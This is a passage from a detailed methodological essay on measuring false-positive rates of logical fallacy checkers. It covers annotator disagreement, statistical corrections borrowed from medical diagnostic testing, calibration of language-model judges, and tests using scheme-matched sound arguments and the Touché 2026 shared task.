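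The rule for handling split texts can also change which checker looks better. Suppose a second checker flags 30 agreed fallacies, 5 agreed non-fallacies and only 3 split texts. If the split texts are dropped, its false-positive rate is 12.5%, worse than the first checker's 10%. If they are counted as negatives, its rate is 12.3%, much better than the first checker's 29.2%. Reporting only the first comparison would favor the first checker, which flags five times as many split texts.

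Reporting the range from 10% to 29.2% shows readers how much the result depends on how the split texts are labeled. This range assumes that all the split texts belong in the same class. If further evidence settled each text separately, the rate could fall anywhere from 8% to 34.5%. It would be 8% (4/50) if the 15 flagged texts were fallacious and the 10 unflagged ones were sound, and 34.5% (19/55) if the flagged texts were sound and the unflagged ones were fallacious.

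Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) use similar bounds for unchecked model answers in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. They calculate accuracy once as if all the unchecked answers were wrong and once as if all were right. They also point out that such bounds are not confidence intervals. Collecting more texts would make the estimate for Ana and Ben more precise, but it would not narrow the gap between 10% and 29.2% if they still disagreed on a quarter of the texts.

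If a paper publishes the three fractions 30/35, 4/40 and 15/25, readers can do all of these calculations or apply their own rule. They can also see that most of this checker's questionable flags fall on disputed texts.

### When the dispute is only about the type

Disagreement about the type of fallacy doesn't change the detection rates above, but it inflates the error count when testers count errors by type. A strawman flag is then a false positive if the gold label is anything else, even another fallacy.

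In an invented test of 200 passages, half are sound. Twenty passages have the gold label "strawman", and the checker labels 18 of them correctly. Another 10 have the gold label "appeal to ridicule", although "strawman" would be just as defensible, and the checker labels 8 of these "strawman". It also labels 2 passages "strawman" where that label is plainly wrong.

With single gold labels, the checker wrongly labels 10 of the 180 non-strawman passages as strawman, a false-positive rate of 5.6%. Its precision for strawman is 18/28, or 64%. If the tester accepts either label for the ten ambiguous passages and leaves them out of the strawman negatives, 8 of the 10 errors become defensible answers. The false-positive rate falls to 2/170, or 1.2%, and precision rises to 26/28, or 93%. Under the single-label rule, each of those 8 answers counts as both a false strawman and a missed appeal to ridicule.

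The 100 sound passages do not affect the difference between the two scores. A large difference shows that the gold labels are too narrow about fallacy types, but it does not measure whether the checker flags sound arguments.

### Corrections from medical testing

*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* notes that medical tests rarely have a perfect reference, and some have none. Statisticians have therefore developed ways to correct for errors in the reference. These methods fall into two groups, depending on whether the reference's error rates are already known.

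In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the notation used here, with q for the share of passages that a checker flags, it is:

p = (q − f) / (t − f)

Suppose a checker flags 116 of 1,000 passages from a newspaper archive, and it is known to detect 90% of fallacious passages and wrongly flag 10% of sound ones. The estimated share of fallacious passages is (0.116 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 2%. Using the raw flag rate of 11.6% instead would overestimate that share almost sixfold.

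The Rogan–Gladen estimator corrects the estimated share of fallacies, but it takes the checker's false-positive rate as an input and does not correct it. If that rate was measured against faulty gold labels, the estimated share can even be negative. In the first illustration, the measured false-positive rate was 24.5% and the measured recall would be 365/450, or 81.1%, which would give an estimated share of −23% for the archive.

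A different formula corrects the false-positive rate itself. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, describe a method by Staquet and colleagues that is equivalent to an earlier one by Gart and Buck. It assumes that the errors of test and reference are independent and that the reference's error rates are known. For a fallacy checker, one can write it as:

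f = (a × all flags − flags on gold fallacies) / (a × all passages − gold fallacies)

The subtraction removes the truly fallacious passages from the numerator and denominator and leaves the sound ones, multiplied by a + b − 1 in both. That factor cancels, so the formula requires a but not b. In the first illustration, the checker flags 500 passages, 365 of them gold fallacies. With a at 0.8, the corrected rate is (400 − 365) / (800 − 450), or 35/350, which equals the true rate of 10%.

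However, the result depends heavily on a. The table shows the formula's results for the same data under different assumptions about how many fallacies the annotators catch.

| Assumed share of fallacies that annotators catch | Corrected false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 70% | −6.0% |
| 75% | 3.3% |
| 80% | 10.0% |
| 85% | 15.0% |
| 90% | 18.9% |
| 100% | 24.5% |

If *a* is off by five percentage points, the answer in this illustration is off by five or more. Testers would usually have to estimate *a* from passages whose status seems certain, which are likely to be easy ones. An estimate from an entrance test like LogicClimate's would probably be too high, making the correction too small.

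Umemneku Chikere and colleagues applied the method to data from a study of a cell test for precancerous changes in people with HIV. The reference was a biopsy, which an earlier study had found detected 74% of cases and correctly cleared 91% of patients without the changes. Of 199 patients with a negative biopsy, 22 had a positive cell test, a measured false-positive rate of 11%. The correction lowered this rate to about 4% and raised the test's estimated sensitivity from 65% to 89%. Doctors could decide differently about the test depending on which figures they used.

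In simulations with independent errors, the method generally recovered the true values. It sometimes returned impossible values, below 0 or above 1, when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of patients were ill. When the errors of the test and the reference were correlated, both it and a rival method by Brenner gave wrong answers.

The correction fails in such cases, as the 100 sound arguments and 100 correctly labelled fallacies show. The annotators catch every fallacy, so a is 1. Of the 200 passages, 115 are labelled as fallacies, and 105 of the checker's 110 flags are on those passages. The corrected rate is (110 − 105) / (200 − 115), or 5.9%, the same misleading figure that the correction was supposed to fix. Knowing the annotators' error rates perfectly doesn't help, because the formula doesn't account for whether the checker makes the same errors.

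### Corrections for language models used as judges

Since 2025, researchers have applied the same statistics to language models that grade other models' answers. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use the Rogan–Gladen estimator to estimate the share of answers that are correct from the share that a judge accepts. They measure the judge's error rates on a calibration set, a smaller sample with human labels. Their confidence intervals reflect the limited size of both the test set and the calibration set.

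For example, a judge might accept 90% of correct answers and reject 70% of wrong ones. Its raw score is then too high for a model whose true accuracy is below 75% and too low for a model above that. Correcting the score with a calibration set of human labels removes this bias, but the set has to be fairly large. In one scenario with this judge, it took about 200 labels to narrow the 95% interval to less than 10 percentage points.

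*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same estimator and its large-sample behaviour. All of this work treats the human labels as the truth and the language model as the source of error. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that annotators agree or have settled their disagreements by a fixed procedure, and they leave systematic disagreement to future work. That assumption excludes the problem a correction would have to solve in a fallacy dataset, which is disagreement among the annotators.

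A second assumption is that the judge's error rates are the same in the calibration and test sets. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when they differ. It summarises a judge's accuracy by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 and equals 0 for a judge that guesses. The correction divides by J, so when J is low, small mistakes in the error rates cause large errors in the corrected estimate.

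Fiedler found that J can vary widely for the same judge. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when it graded answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 when it graded answers by Gemma 3. One biology comparison that reused the same calibration for both models ranked the wrong model higher, and its confidence interval excluded the correct result. A fallacy checker may vary in the same way between quiz examples and political debates, so error rates measured on one dataset may not apply to another.

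Correcting a judge also often saves no human work. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairs of a model and a judge on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with known answers. Calibrating the judge required fewer human labels than checking a random sample of answers in only 6 pairs. These conditions favoured calibration, because an answer key settled every dispute and the calculation left out the work of finding enough correct and incorrect answers.

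### Estimating error rates without a gold standard

Latent-class models can be used without knowing the truth or the error rates in advance. The true status of each passage is treated as a hidden category, and the model is fitted to find the share of passages in each category and the error rates that best explain the pattern of verdicts. In 1980, Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed how to do this with two diagnostic tests and two populations with different rates of a disease.

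*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applies their method to machine-learning classifiers. For fallacies, the two tests could be the annotators and the checker. The table shows the expected verdicts on two invented collections of 1,000 passages, using the error rates from the first illustration.

| Verdicts | Half of the passages fallacious | One-fifth fallacious |
|---|---|---|
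| Both see a fallacy | 365 | 152 |
| Only the annotators do | 85 | 88 |
| Only the checker does | 135 | 108 |
| Neither does | 415 | 652 |

Each of the two collections provides three independent numbers, because the fourth follows from the total. Together, these six numbers are enough to find six unknowns: the share of fallacies in each collection, the annotators' two error rates, and the checker's two error rates. The checker's measured false-positive rate is 24.5% in one collection and 14.2% in the other, although its true rate is the same in both. This difference helps separate the checker's own errors from fallacies the annotators missed.

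The calculation assumes that the annotators and the checker err independently and that their error rates are the same in both collections. The share of fallacies must also differ between the two collections. But a collection with more fallacies will often come from a different source, with easier or harder passages, which can change the error rates. When there is only one collection, *Online Performance Estimation* suggests splitting it with another latent-class analysis, but the split then also depends on a model.

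*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proves that three judges' error rates can be calculated from their verdicts on a single population if the judges err independently, while two judges are generally not enough. It also reports substantial dependence between real judges, including two built on the same underlying model. The strength of that dependence can't be calculated from the verdicts, so it has to be estimated from other evidence, such as human checks.

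Medical researchers face the same limit. Three tests produce only eight possible combinations of results, which are too few to estimate a model that allows for every correlation. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* handles this in a cancer-screening example by assuming, among other things, that the reference never gives a false positive and that its errors are independent of the test's. Such assumptions can be reasonable when the reference is a recorded cancer diagnosis, but they are much harder to defend when it comes from annotators who read the same persuasive sentence as the checker.

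Asking one model the same question repeatedly doesn't produce independent judgments. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) collected ten verdicts per item from each of seven models on whether an answer matched a reference answer. On the balanced part of the data, a model's ten verdicts carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

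A latent-class model that assumed repeated verdicts were independent produced 95% intervals for the judges' false-positive rate that missed the value calculated from human labels in all 42 settings. After the researchers added a parameter for the correlation between repeated verdicts, 90% of the intervals on the balanced data contained that value. The parameter accounts for correlation among one judge model's answers, but not for mistakes that a judge model shares with human annotators.

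### Whether a disputed passage has a true status

Every correction so far assumes that a passage is either fallacious or sound, just as a patient either has an infection or doesn't, and that people merely fail to see which. This is reasonable for some disputes. The dispute over disinfectants and Covid-19, for example, depends on a fact, so a correction could in principle allow for annotators who get it wrong.

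Other disputes, such as the one over an honest appeal to a cardiologist, come from different definitions of a fallacy. These items have a correct label only once someone chooses a definition. If no one does, the labels inferred by a latent-class model will rest on an unstated one.

Suppose three readers judge 100 passages. Two are strict and use the entailment definition, and the third follows Walton. All three see a fallacy in 40 passages and none in another 40. Only the strict readers flag the remaining 20, which are honest appeals to experts. A latent-class model can fit these verdicts perfectly with the strict readers' error rates set to zero. Under that fit, 60 passages are fallacious and the third reader misses 20 of them.

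If the panel has two Walton readers and one strict reader, the same model labels 40 passages as fallacious and estimates that the strict reader wrongly flags a third of the rest. For a checker that flags the 40 clear fallacies and the 20 expert appeals, the estimated false-positive rate is 0% with the first panel and 33% with the second, even though the arguments and the checker are the same.

The hardest cases are passages on which experts accept the same definition and the same facts, discuss their reasons and still disagree. Even if a single right answer exists, a or b can't be measured for those passages if no evidence could show which expert is wrong, so the formulas can't be applied. Adding annotators doesn't necessarily resolve the disagreement. Weber-Genzel and colleagues cite an earlier project that collected 100 judgements per item on whether one statement follows from another,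 and most items still had more than one label.

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues argue that gold labels may not exist for many contested items. They distinguish people who interpret an item differently from people who find several answers reasonable but have to pick one. Suppose 20 of 100 readers see a definite fallacy, 20 see none, and 60 find both verdicts reasonable. If the guidelines tell them to flag anything doubtful, 80 will vote "fallacy". If the guidelines favour the writer, only 20 will, so the majority label reverses even though no reader has changed their mind about the passage.

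Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting people mark every answer they find reasonable. They tested five commercial language models as judges of toxic comments. The judge chosen by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one chosen when they allowed for several reasonable answers. Annotators of fallacies face a similar choice whenever a form offers only "fallacy" and "no fallacy", although judging toxicity is different from judging reasoning.

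Testers can still measure how a checker's flags relate to readers' judgements when passages have no agreed status. Lee and colleagues suggest that the target for such passages may have to be a distribution of human judgements instead of one true label. *Whose Gold?* (2026) measures language-model judges against different populations of annotators separately to see whether the choice of population changes the result. The 21.9% that the half-and-half rule gives for Ana and Ben's 100 texts is still meaningful even if the 25 split texts have no true status, but it would change with a different pair of readers.

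## What the "no fallacy" class contains and what it leaves untested

A false-positive rate can mislead even when every label in the dataset is correct. The rate is an average over the negative class, so if most of that class is easy to recognise as harmless, a checker can get a low rate without being able to tell good reasoning from bad.

Suppose one speaker argues that glaciers will keep shrinking because a climatologist says so, and another argues the same because a talk-show host says so. Both arguments follow the scheme for expert opinion, but only the first cites someone with expertise in the field. On Walton's approach, the first argument is a scheme-matched negative for the fallacy of appeal to authority, meaning a sound argument that uses the same scheme as the fallacy. A checker that flags every argument of the form "this person says so" catches the fallacy but also flags the sound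 argument, which is a false positive.

If a checker mistakes honest appeals to experts for fallacies, its measured false-positive rate depends on the share of such appeals in the negative class. Suppose a test has 100 correctly labelled negatives: 50 off-topic remarks and bare opinions, 47 arguments that use other patterns, and 3 honest appeals to experts. If the checker flags only those 3, its false-positive rate is 3%. If 50 of the 100 were honest appeals to experts, the same checker would have a rate of 50%. Statistical corrections for annotator error can't fix this, because the labels are already correct.

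### The negative classes of four datasets

Singh and colleagues had two annotators sort 183 negatives from four datasets into arguments that use one of the schemes behind CoCoLoFa's eight fallacy types ("scheme-matched"), other arguments, and passages that are not arguments. The table's last column gives the share of each dataset's negative class that a ModernBERT classifier trained on CoCoLoFa flagged as fallacious.

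| Dataset | Items sorted | Scheme-matched | Other arguments | Not arguments | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoLoFa | 30 | 1 | 28 | 1 | 16.6% |
| Reddit corpus | 30 | 1 | 17 | 12 | 16.3% |
| MAFALDA | 63 | 1 | 29 | 33 | 7.9% |
| Argotario | 60 | 0 | 21 | 39 | 11.7% |

Only 3 of the 183 items were scheme-matched. Singh and colleagues say this is because sound arguments are a broad category. Each fallacy type corresponds to one scheme, while a sound argument can use any of the more than sixty in Walton's catalogue. A worker told to write a comment without a fallacy will therefore rarely write an honest appeal to an expert.

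The annotators agreed on 86.3% of the items, with a kappa of 0.74, but when one of them put an item in the scheme-matched category, the other had done so only half the time. They settled their differences by discussion, so the count of three depends partly on how a few conversations went. The samples are also small. For CoCoLoFa, 1 item in 30 gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6% to 17%.

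CoCoLoFa may label more valid arguments that share a scheme with a fallacy as fallacies than as "no fallacy". Two linguists found 12 "fallacy-like" but valid comments among 237, and all 12 had fallacy labels. If that rate holds for the whole dataset, about 390 such arguments are labelled as fallacies. If 1 in 30 negatives is also such an argument, only about 100 are labelled correctly. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that most valid uses of these schemes in CoCoLoFa train a model to flag them.

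The frequency of scheme-matched arguments affects how many wrong flags to expect, although Singh and colleagues call it irrelevant because a tool for finding fallacies in arguments can't avoid correct ones. If scheme-matched arguments are this rare, a rate dominated by easier passages could be the right one. Suppose a checker flags 15% of ordinary sound passages and 60% of scheme-matched ones. Its false-positive rate would be about 16% on a forum where 2% of the sound passages are scheme-matched, and 33% on a science news site where 40% are. The four datasets don't show which case is typical, since they contain comments written on request, answers from a game and Reddit posts that someone had accused of a fallacy.

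### Negatives from a different source

Negatives borrowed from another dataset can make the test even easier. *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* pairs fallacies from LOGIC with SNLI sentences, which start from photo captions. A typical valid item might infer that a man is playing an instrument because he is playing a guitar on a stage. Such items contain no appeals to experts or warnings about consequences, so a checker that accepts anything resembling a caption would have a false-positive rate near zero.

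Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence (2023), in *Detecting Argumentative Fallacies in the Wild*, borrowed negatives for a different reason. They wanted to train checkers on fallacies from US presidential debates as well as Reddit, but the debate corpus has no negative class. Their combined corpus has this composition:

| Source | Appeal to authority | Appeal to majority | Slippery slope | Ad hominem | No fallacy |
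|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit corpus | 212 | 196 | 228 | 0 | 1,650 |
| Presidential debates | 208 | 0 | 48 | 146 | 0 |

A program that flagged anything that sounded like a presidential debate would catch 402 of the 1,038 fallacies (39%), including every ad hominem, with no false positives. It would be useless on a real debate because it would flag every sentence.

Language models do pick up shortcuts of this kind. Singh and colleagues cite work by Gururangan and colleagues, who could recover the labels of natural language inference datasets from the hypothesis alone, even though the label is supposed to depend on the premise. A tester who needs borrowed negatives can reduce the risk by taking both fallacies and sound passages from every source. If that isn't possible, the tester can train a classifier only to recognise the source, to see how well a checker could score by using the shortcut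 alone.

### Hand-built pairs and edited fallacies

Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence also built a small test with one sound argument (the negative) and one fallacious argument for each of seven argumentation schemes. For position to know, the sound argument relies on a New Yorker who says that City Hall is in Lower Manhattan, and the fallacious one relies on a London cab driver who says that the best way to reach Tower Bridge is by cab. The cab driver knows the city too, but has an interest in the answer. For popular practice, the sound argument defends wearing black at a funeral because most people do, and the fallacious one defends driving ten miles an hour over the speed limit for the same reason.

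Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence tested a classifier built on word embeddings, a fine-tuned RoBERTa model, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to Singh and colleagues, both the trained and the generative models struggled to separate the sound arguments from the fallacious ones. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence traced some of the failures to matching vocabulary. The test had only seven sound arguments, so each one changes the false-positive rate by about 14 percentage points. The results can therefore show that models mistake sound arguments for fallacies, but not how often.

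Even these hand-written labels are open to dispute. The sound appeal to expert opinion cites a professor of virology on how viruses spread. The fallacious one states that Stephen Hawking was an expert on AI and cites his view that AI could end the human race. A reader who accepts the premise that Hawking was an expert sees no difference between the two arguments, and spotting the fault in that premise requires knowing what he worked on.

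An easier way to get a sound counterpart to a fallacy is to edit the fallacy as little as possible, for example by replacing "talk-show host" with "climatologist". *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2026), a preprint by Navyansh Singh and colleagues, uses negatives of this kind. Singh and colleagues summarise the result as a real and persistent bias towards flagging arguments as fallacious, although the earlier paper did not connect it to argumentation schemes.

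Singh and colleagues rejected this method for their new study because an edited argument keeps most of the fallacy's wording. If a checker flags it, nobody can tell whether the checker responded to the scheme or to the leftover words. Writing a new argument removes those words but introduces other differences, such as new examples and a different writer, so they added a second set of new arguments for comparison.

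### Generating matched and wrong-scheme arguments

Singh and colleagues took fallacious comments from CoCoLoFa and had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash write two sound arguments for each, on the same topic and with a similar tone and length. One, the matched argument, uses the same argument scheme as the fallacy but answers the critical question that the fallacy fails. The other, the wrong-scheme argument, uses the scheme of one of the other seven fallacy types. For example, if the original comment cites a talk-show host on the climate, the matched argument might cite a climatologist, and the wrong-scheme argument might generalise from measurements at hundreds of weather stations.

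The prompts specified what counts as a repair for each type. For expert opinion, Gemini had to name a relevant expert with the minimum credential and nothing more. For a hasty generalization, it had to supply an adequate sample and could not simply add "might" or "could" to the conclusion. For a false dilemma, it could either show that the two options are the only ones or name a third. An argument that names a third option no longer presents a choice between two, so it is doubtful whether it still matches the scheme. Singh and colleagues call false dilemma the hardest type to repair.

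A second language model, DeepSeek-V3, then checked whether each matched argument kept to the scheme, answered the critical question and supported the original conclusion. It removed 128 arguments, nearly all because they had drifted from the scheme, and kept 655. The filter may have favoured arguments whose scheme is easy to recognise. But even if the classifier had passed all 128 rejected arguments, it would still have flagged about 49% of the full set.

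DeepSeek checked the wrong-scheme arguments for tone, topic and whether the scheme had changed, but not for whether they answered their critical questions. It kept 738. The same procedure produced 387 matched and 389 wrong-scheme arguments from the Reddit corpus. Singh and colleagues released all four sets as Scheme Foils. A team can run its existing checker on the matched arguments and compare the result with the false-positive rate it has published.

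### What the trained classifiers flagged

Each classifier in the study chooses between eight fallacy types and "none". The table compares how often the classifiers flagged the datasets' own negatives with how often they flagged the matched arguments.

| Classifier | Trained on | Tested on | Dataset's own negatives | Matched arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | CoCoLoFa | CoCoLoFa | 16.6% | 58.9% |
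| RoBERTa | CoCoLoFa | CoCoLoFa | 19.7% | 70.4% |
| ModernBERT | CoCoLoFa | Reddit corpus | 16.3% | 42.9% |
| ModernBERT | Reddit corpus | Reddit corpus | 5.7% | 62.0% |

When Singh and colleagues trained a model on Reddit comments, the gap was 56.3 percentage points, more than double the 26.6 points for the model trained on CoCoLoFa and tested on Reddit. This suggests that unfamiliar text does not explain the CoCoLoFa model's gap. However, the Reddit-trained model is a weak classifier. Its accuracy on the Reddit development set was 60.4%, compared with 49.0% for always giving the most common answer.

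The wrong-scheme arguments help explain the flags. If the classifier were only reacting to careful, machine-written prose, it would label both new arguments about the climate an appeal to authority about equally often. If it responds to the scheme, it should give that label to the climatologist argument and call the weather-station argument a hasty generalization. The results clearly support the second explanation. ModernBERT gave wrong-scheme arguments the label of the scheme they used in 85.9% of cases and the label of the original fallacy in 0.4%. It gave the original fallacy's label to matched arguments 40.9 percentage points more often than to wrong-scheme arguments.

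The effect was weak for false dilemmas, with a gap of 19.4 points, and for appeals to nature, with a gap of 10.7 points, perhaps because the word "natural" is itself a strong cue. In a smaller test on Argotario, the model flagged 78.8% of matched appeals to authority but only 3 of 44 matched generalizations, a lower rate than on Argotario's own negatives.

These results show that the scheme strongly affects what the classifier flags. They don't support the implication of the preprint's title that the classifier detects nothing else. A checker that recognised only schemes would flag sound and fallacious arguments of the same type equally often. But ModernBERT passed 41% of the matched arguments, while the BERT model that Yeh and colleagues trained on CoCoLoFa missed only about 11% of that dataset's fallacies. Either ModernBERT learned something about soundness, or the schemes are less obvious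 in the matched arguments than in the fallacies.

When ModernBERT misclassifies a CoCoLoFa fallacy, it usually predicts "none". Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can classify fallacies but not detect them. However, a model that only recognised schemes would also predict "none" whenever it failed to recognise one, so these errors fit both explanations.

The wrong-scheme arguments also show how much the false-positive rate depends on how the arguments were written. ModernBERT flagged 93.5% of them, compared with 58.9% of the matched arguments, although both sets were supposed to contain sound uses of the same eight schemes. The prompts for the two sets differed in more than the scheme, although Singh and colleagues say that the sets differ only in that respect. Only the matched arguments had to keep the original conclusion, and only for the wrong-scheme arguments did Gemini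 have to check that a reader would identify the target type. That instruction probably made the schemes more obvious.

### Language models and the wording of the question

Singh and colleagues repeated the test in August 2026 with three language models that had no special training for the task: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5, and Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model. One prompt listed the eight fallacy types and asked for one of them or "none". Another asked only whether the argument commits a logical fallacy, yes or no. The last two columns give the flag rate on matched arguments minus the rate on CoCoLoFa's own negatives, in percentage points.

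| Model | CoCoLoFa's own negatives, list of types | Matched arguments, list of types | Gap, list of types | Gap, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% | +13.5 | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% | +12.6 | −33.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% | +0.5 | −25.6 |

When given the list of types, both Claude models flagged matched arguments more often than ordinary negatives, while Qwen showed no clear difference. When asked the yes-or-no question, all three models flagged ordinary negatives more often. For a checker that uses the yes-or-no question, a false-positive rate measured on CoCoLoFa's negative class would therefore overstate how often it flags matched arguments.

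Singh and colleagues suggest that the list of types makes a model commit to a particular fallacy, and that most ordinary negatives fit none of the eight. A yes-or-no question doesn't require the model to pick one. The labels may also contribute. CoCoLoFa's "none" comments can contain fallacies outside the eight types, such as personal attacks, and a model that notices one should answer "yes". Some may also contain one of the eight, since the linguists who relabelled part of the dataset often disagreed about "none". The matched arguments had at least passed a check for soundness. Some of the flags on ordinary negatives could therefore be correct, but only rereading the flagged comments would show how many.

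The models' choice of label was more stable than their flag rate. When given the list of types, all three models labeled matched arguments with the original fallacy more often than wrong-scheme arguments, by 31.0 points for Sonnet, 45.6 for Haiku and 25.5 for Qwen. Singh and colleagues put more weight on this comparison because the same procedure produced both sets of arguments. It is good evidence that the models' labels follow the scheme. But anyone using a checker to decide whether an argument is fallacious depends on the flag rate, which changed direction with the wording of the question.

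The models also had to answer without reasoning step by step. With such reasoning, a model could work through critical questions before answering, such as whether the cited person is an expert in the field. The study doesn't show whether that would reduce the flags on matched arguments.

### Whether the matched arguments are sound

Flagging a matched argument is a false positive only if the argument is sound. Three undergraduate volunteers, who did not know what the study was testing, read 72 of the arguments that DeepSeek had kept. They saw each argument with its scheme and critical question and judged it valid, invalid or borderline. By majority vote, 67 of the 72 (93.1%) were valid. The other five all belonged to two types, appeal to authority (7 of 9 valid) and hasty generalization (6 of 9). Agreement between the volunteers, measured by Gwet's AC1, was 0.69 when invalid and borderline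 were combined. The researchers had also planted eight fallacies from the original datasets, and the three volunteers caught seven, seven and six of them.

Of the 53 CoCoLoFa-based arguments that the volunteers confirmed, ModernBERT flagged 30, or 56.6%, which is close to its rate on the full set. For its false-positive rate on these arguments to fall to the 16.6% measured on ordinary negatives, about 25 of the 53 would have to be fallacies that the volunteers missed, and the model would have to have flagged all of them. Ordinary carelessness by the volunteers is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

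A stricter standard could explain the flags, however. The volunteers judged each argument by the critical question that the original fallacy had failed. An appeal to a qualified climatologist answers the question about expertise but may not address whether other experts agree. Gemini also had to supply facts, such as a larger sample, and neither DeepSeek nor the volunteers were asked to check whether those facts were true. The instructions were lenient, passing an argument if a reasonable person would not consider it an error to call it valid. A critic could therefore call many of these arguments borderline. Under the entailment definition, nearly all of them would be fallacies and the flags would be correct.

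In a separate check, three other volunteers confirmed a smaller share of the wrong-scheme arguments as valid, 31 of 40 (77.5%), so ModernBERT's 93.5% flag rate on that set is not a false-positive rate. Even if ModernBERT flagged every invalid argument in the set, it still flagged about 92% of the valid ones.

Singh and colleagues warn against treating 58.9% or 62.0% as the rate a checker would have in use, because a different generator or prompt would give different numbers. They therefore also looked for scheme-matched arguments among the datasets' existing negatives and picked out 25 candidates by hand. The two annotators who had sorted the 183 items confirmed 10 of the 25 without knowing which items were candidates. With the 3 found earlier, this made 13 scheme-matched arguments.

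| Existing negatives | Flagged by ModernBERT | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme-matched arguments | 7 of 13 | 53.8% |
| Other arguments | 21 of 110 | 19.1% |
| Not arguments | 5 of 85 | 5.9% |

The pattern is the same as in the constructed data. In five of the six flagged cases with a clear target scheme, the model named the corresponding fallacy. In the sixth, it called an appeal to the scientific consensus on climate change an appeal to majority. But with only 13 cases, the 95% interval for the first rate runs from 29% to 77%. The hand-picked cases may also resemble fallacies more closely than the average scheme-matched argument does, since close resemblances are the easiest to spot.

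### Touché 2026

*Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026), part of the Touché series of shared tasks on argumentation, tests for the same difficulty. The organisers drew on the Reddit corpus of Sahai and colleagues and chose non-fallacious arguments whose reasoning resembles one of its eight fallacy types. For example, a non-fallacious argument tagged "authority" contains a legitimate appeal to an authority. Singh and colleagues count 473 non-fallacious arguments in total, with 55 to 64 for each type.

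Because Reddit comments often depend on the discussion around them, the organisers used Claude Opus 4.6 to write a self-contained "base" version of each argument. They also made an "enhanced" version, which makes any fallacious reasoning more explicit, according to the Touché (2026) participant guidelines. In the task page's example, someone dismisses Honda after trouble with two cars, and in the enhanced version they add that every Honda ever made is the same and that two cars are all the proof anyone needs.

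ModernBERT, trained on CoCoLoFa, flagged 26.2% of the 473 negatives in Singh and colleagues' base version. It flagged fewer of the ordinary Reddit negatives (16.3%) and more of the matched arguments that Gemini had written from Reddit comments (42.9%). Rewriting comments for the base version made little difference, since the model flagged 24.6% of the originals. Singh and colleagues conclude that choosing arguments that resemble a fallacy is a weaker test than constructing arguments that answer the fallacy's critical question.

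These negatives may only loosely resemble the fallacies they are tagged with. When ModernBERT flagged one, the fallacy type it predicted matched the organisers' tag only 15.1% of the time, close to the 12.5% expected from choosing at random among eight equally common types. If the model were responding to the tagged scheme, the match rate should be much higher, as it was for Gemini's arguments. Neither the task page nor the dataset record from Touché (2026) reports who judged the resemblance or how well the judges agreed, so it is hard to tell whether the tags or the model's answers are wrong.

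The official results of Touché (2026) give recall separately for fallacious and non-fallacious arguments. The false-positive rate is one minus the recall for non-fallacious arguments. The table shows some of the runs.

| Run | Version of the text | Sound arguments flagged | Fallacies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| llm-court-01, first on base text | Base | 16.9% | 78.3% |
| st1-base, second on base text | Base | 12.7% | 63.5% |
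| "base" run by team ooooooo | Base | 55.1% | 92.2% |
| Organisers' baseline | Base | 77.1% | 77.4% |
| Seals-NLP, first on enhanced text | Enhanced | 5.1% | 96.5% |
| tfidf-linearsvc, unranked | Enhanced | 11.9% | 88.7% |

The task is much easier on the enhanced text. The last run in the table uses a linear classifier on weighted word counts, which doesn't represent how an argument fits together, yet it beat every run on base text. The organisers knew the labels when they wrote the enhanced text, so its wording can reveal the label. The 5.1% for Seals-NLP is therefore weak evidence of how often it would flag arguments that people wrote themselves.

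On base text, the best run flagged fallacies more than four times as often as sound arguments chosen to resemble them. A checker that only detected schemes could not do this if the sound arguments show the schemes as clearly as the fallacies do. The organisers' baseline flagged both at the same rate, as such a checker would, but it was a poor classifier in general and labelled almost everything a slippery slope when naming fallacy types.

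The winning run's false-positive rate of 16.9% is also uncertain. The published scores are consistent with the run flagging 20 of 118 arguments labeled sound, which gives a 95% interval of about 11% to 25%. Some of those 20 flags may be correct if Touché kept the Reddit corpus's "no fallacy" labels, which rule out only one fallacy type per comment.
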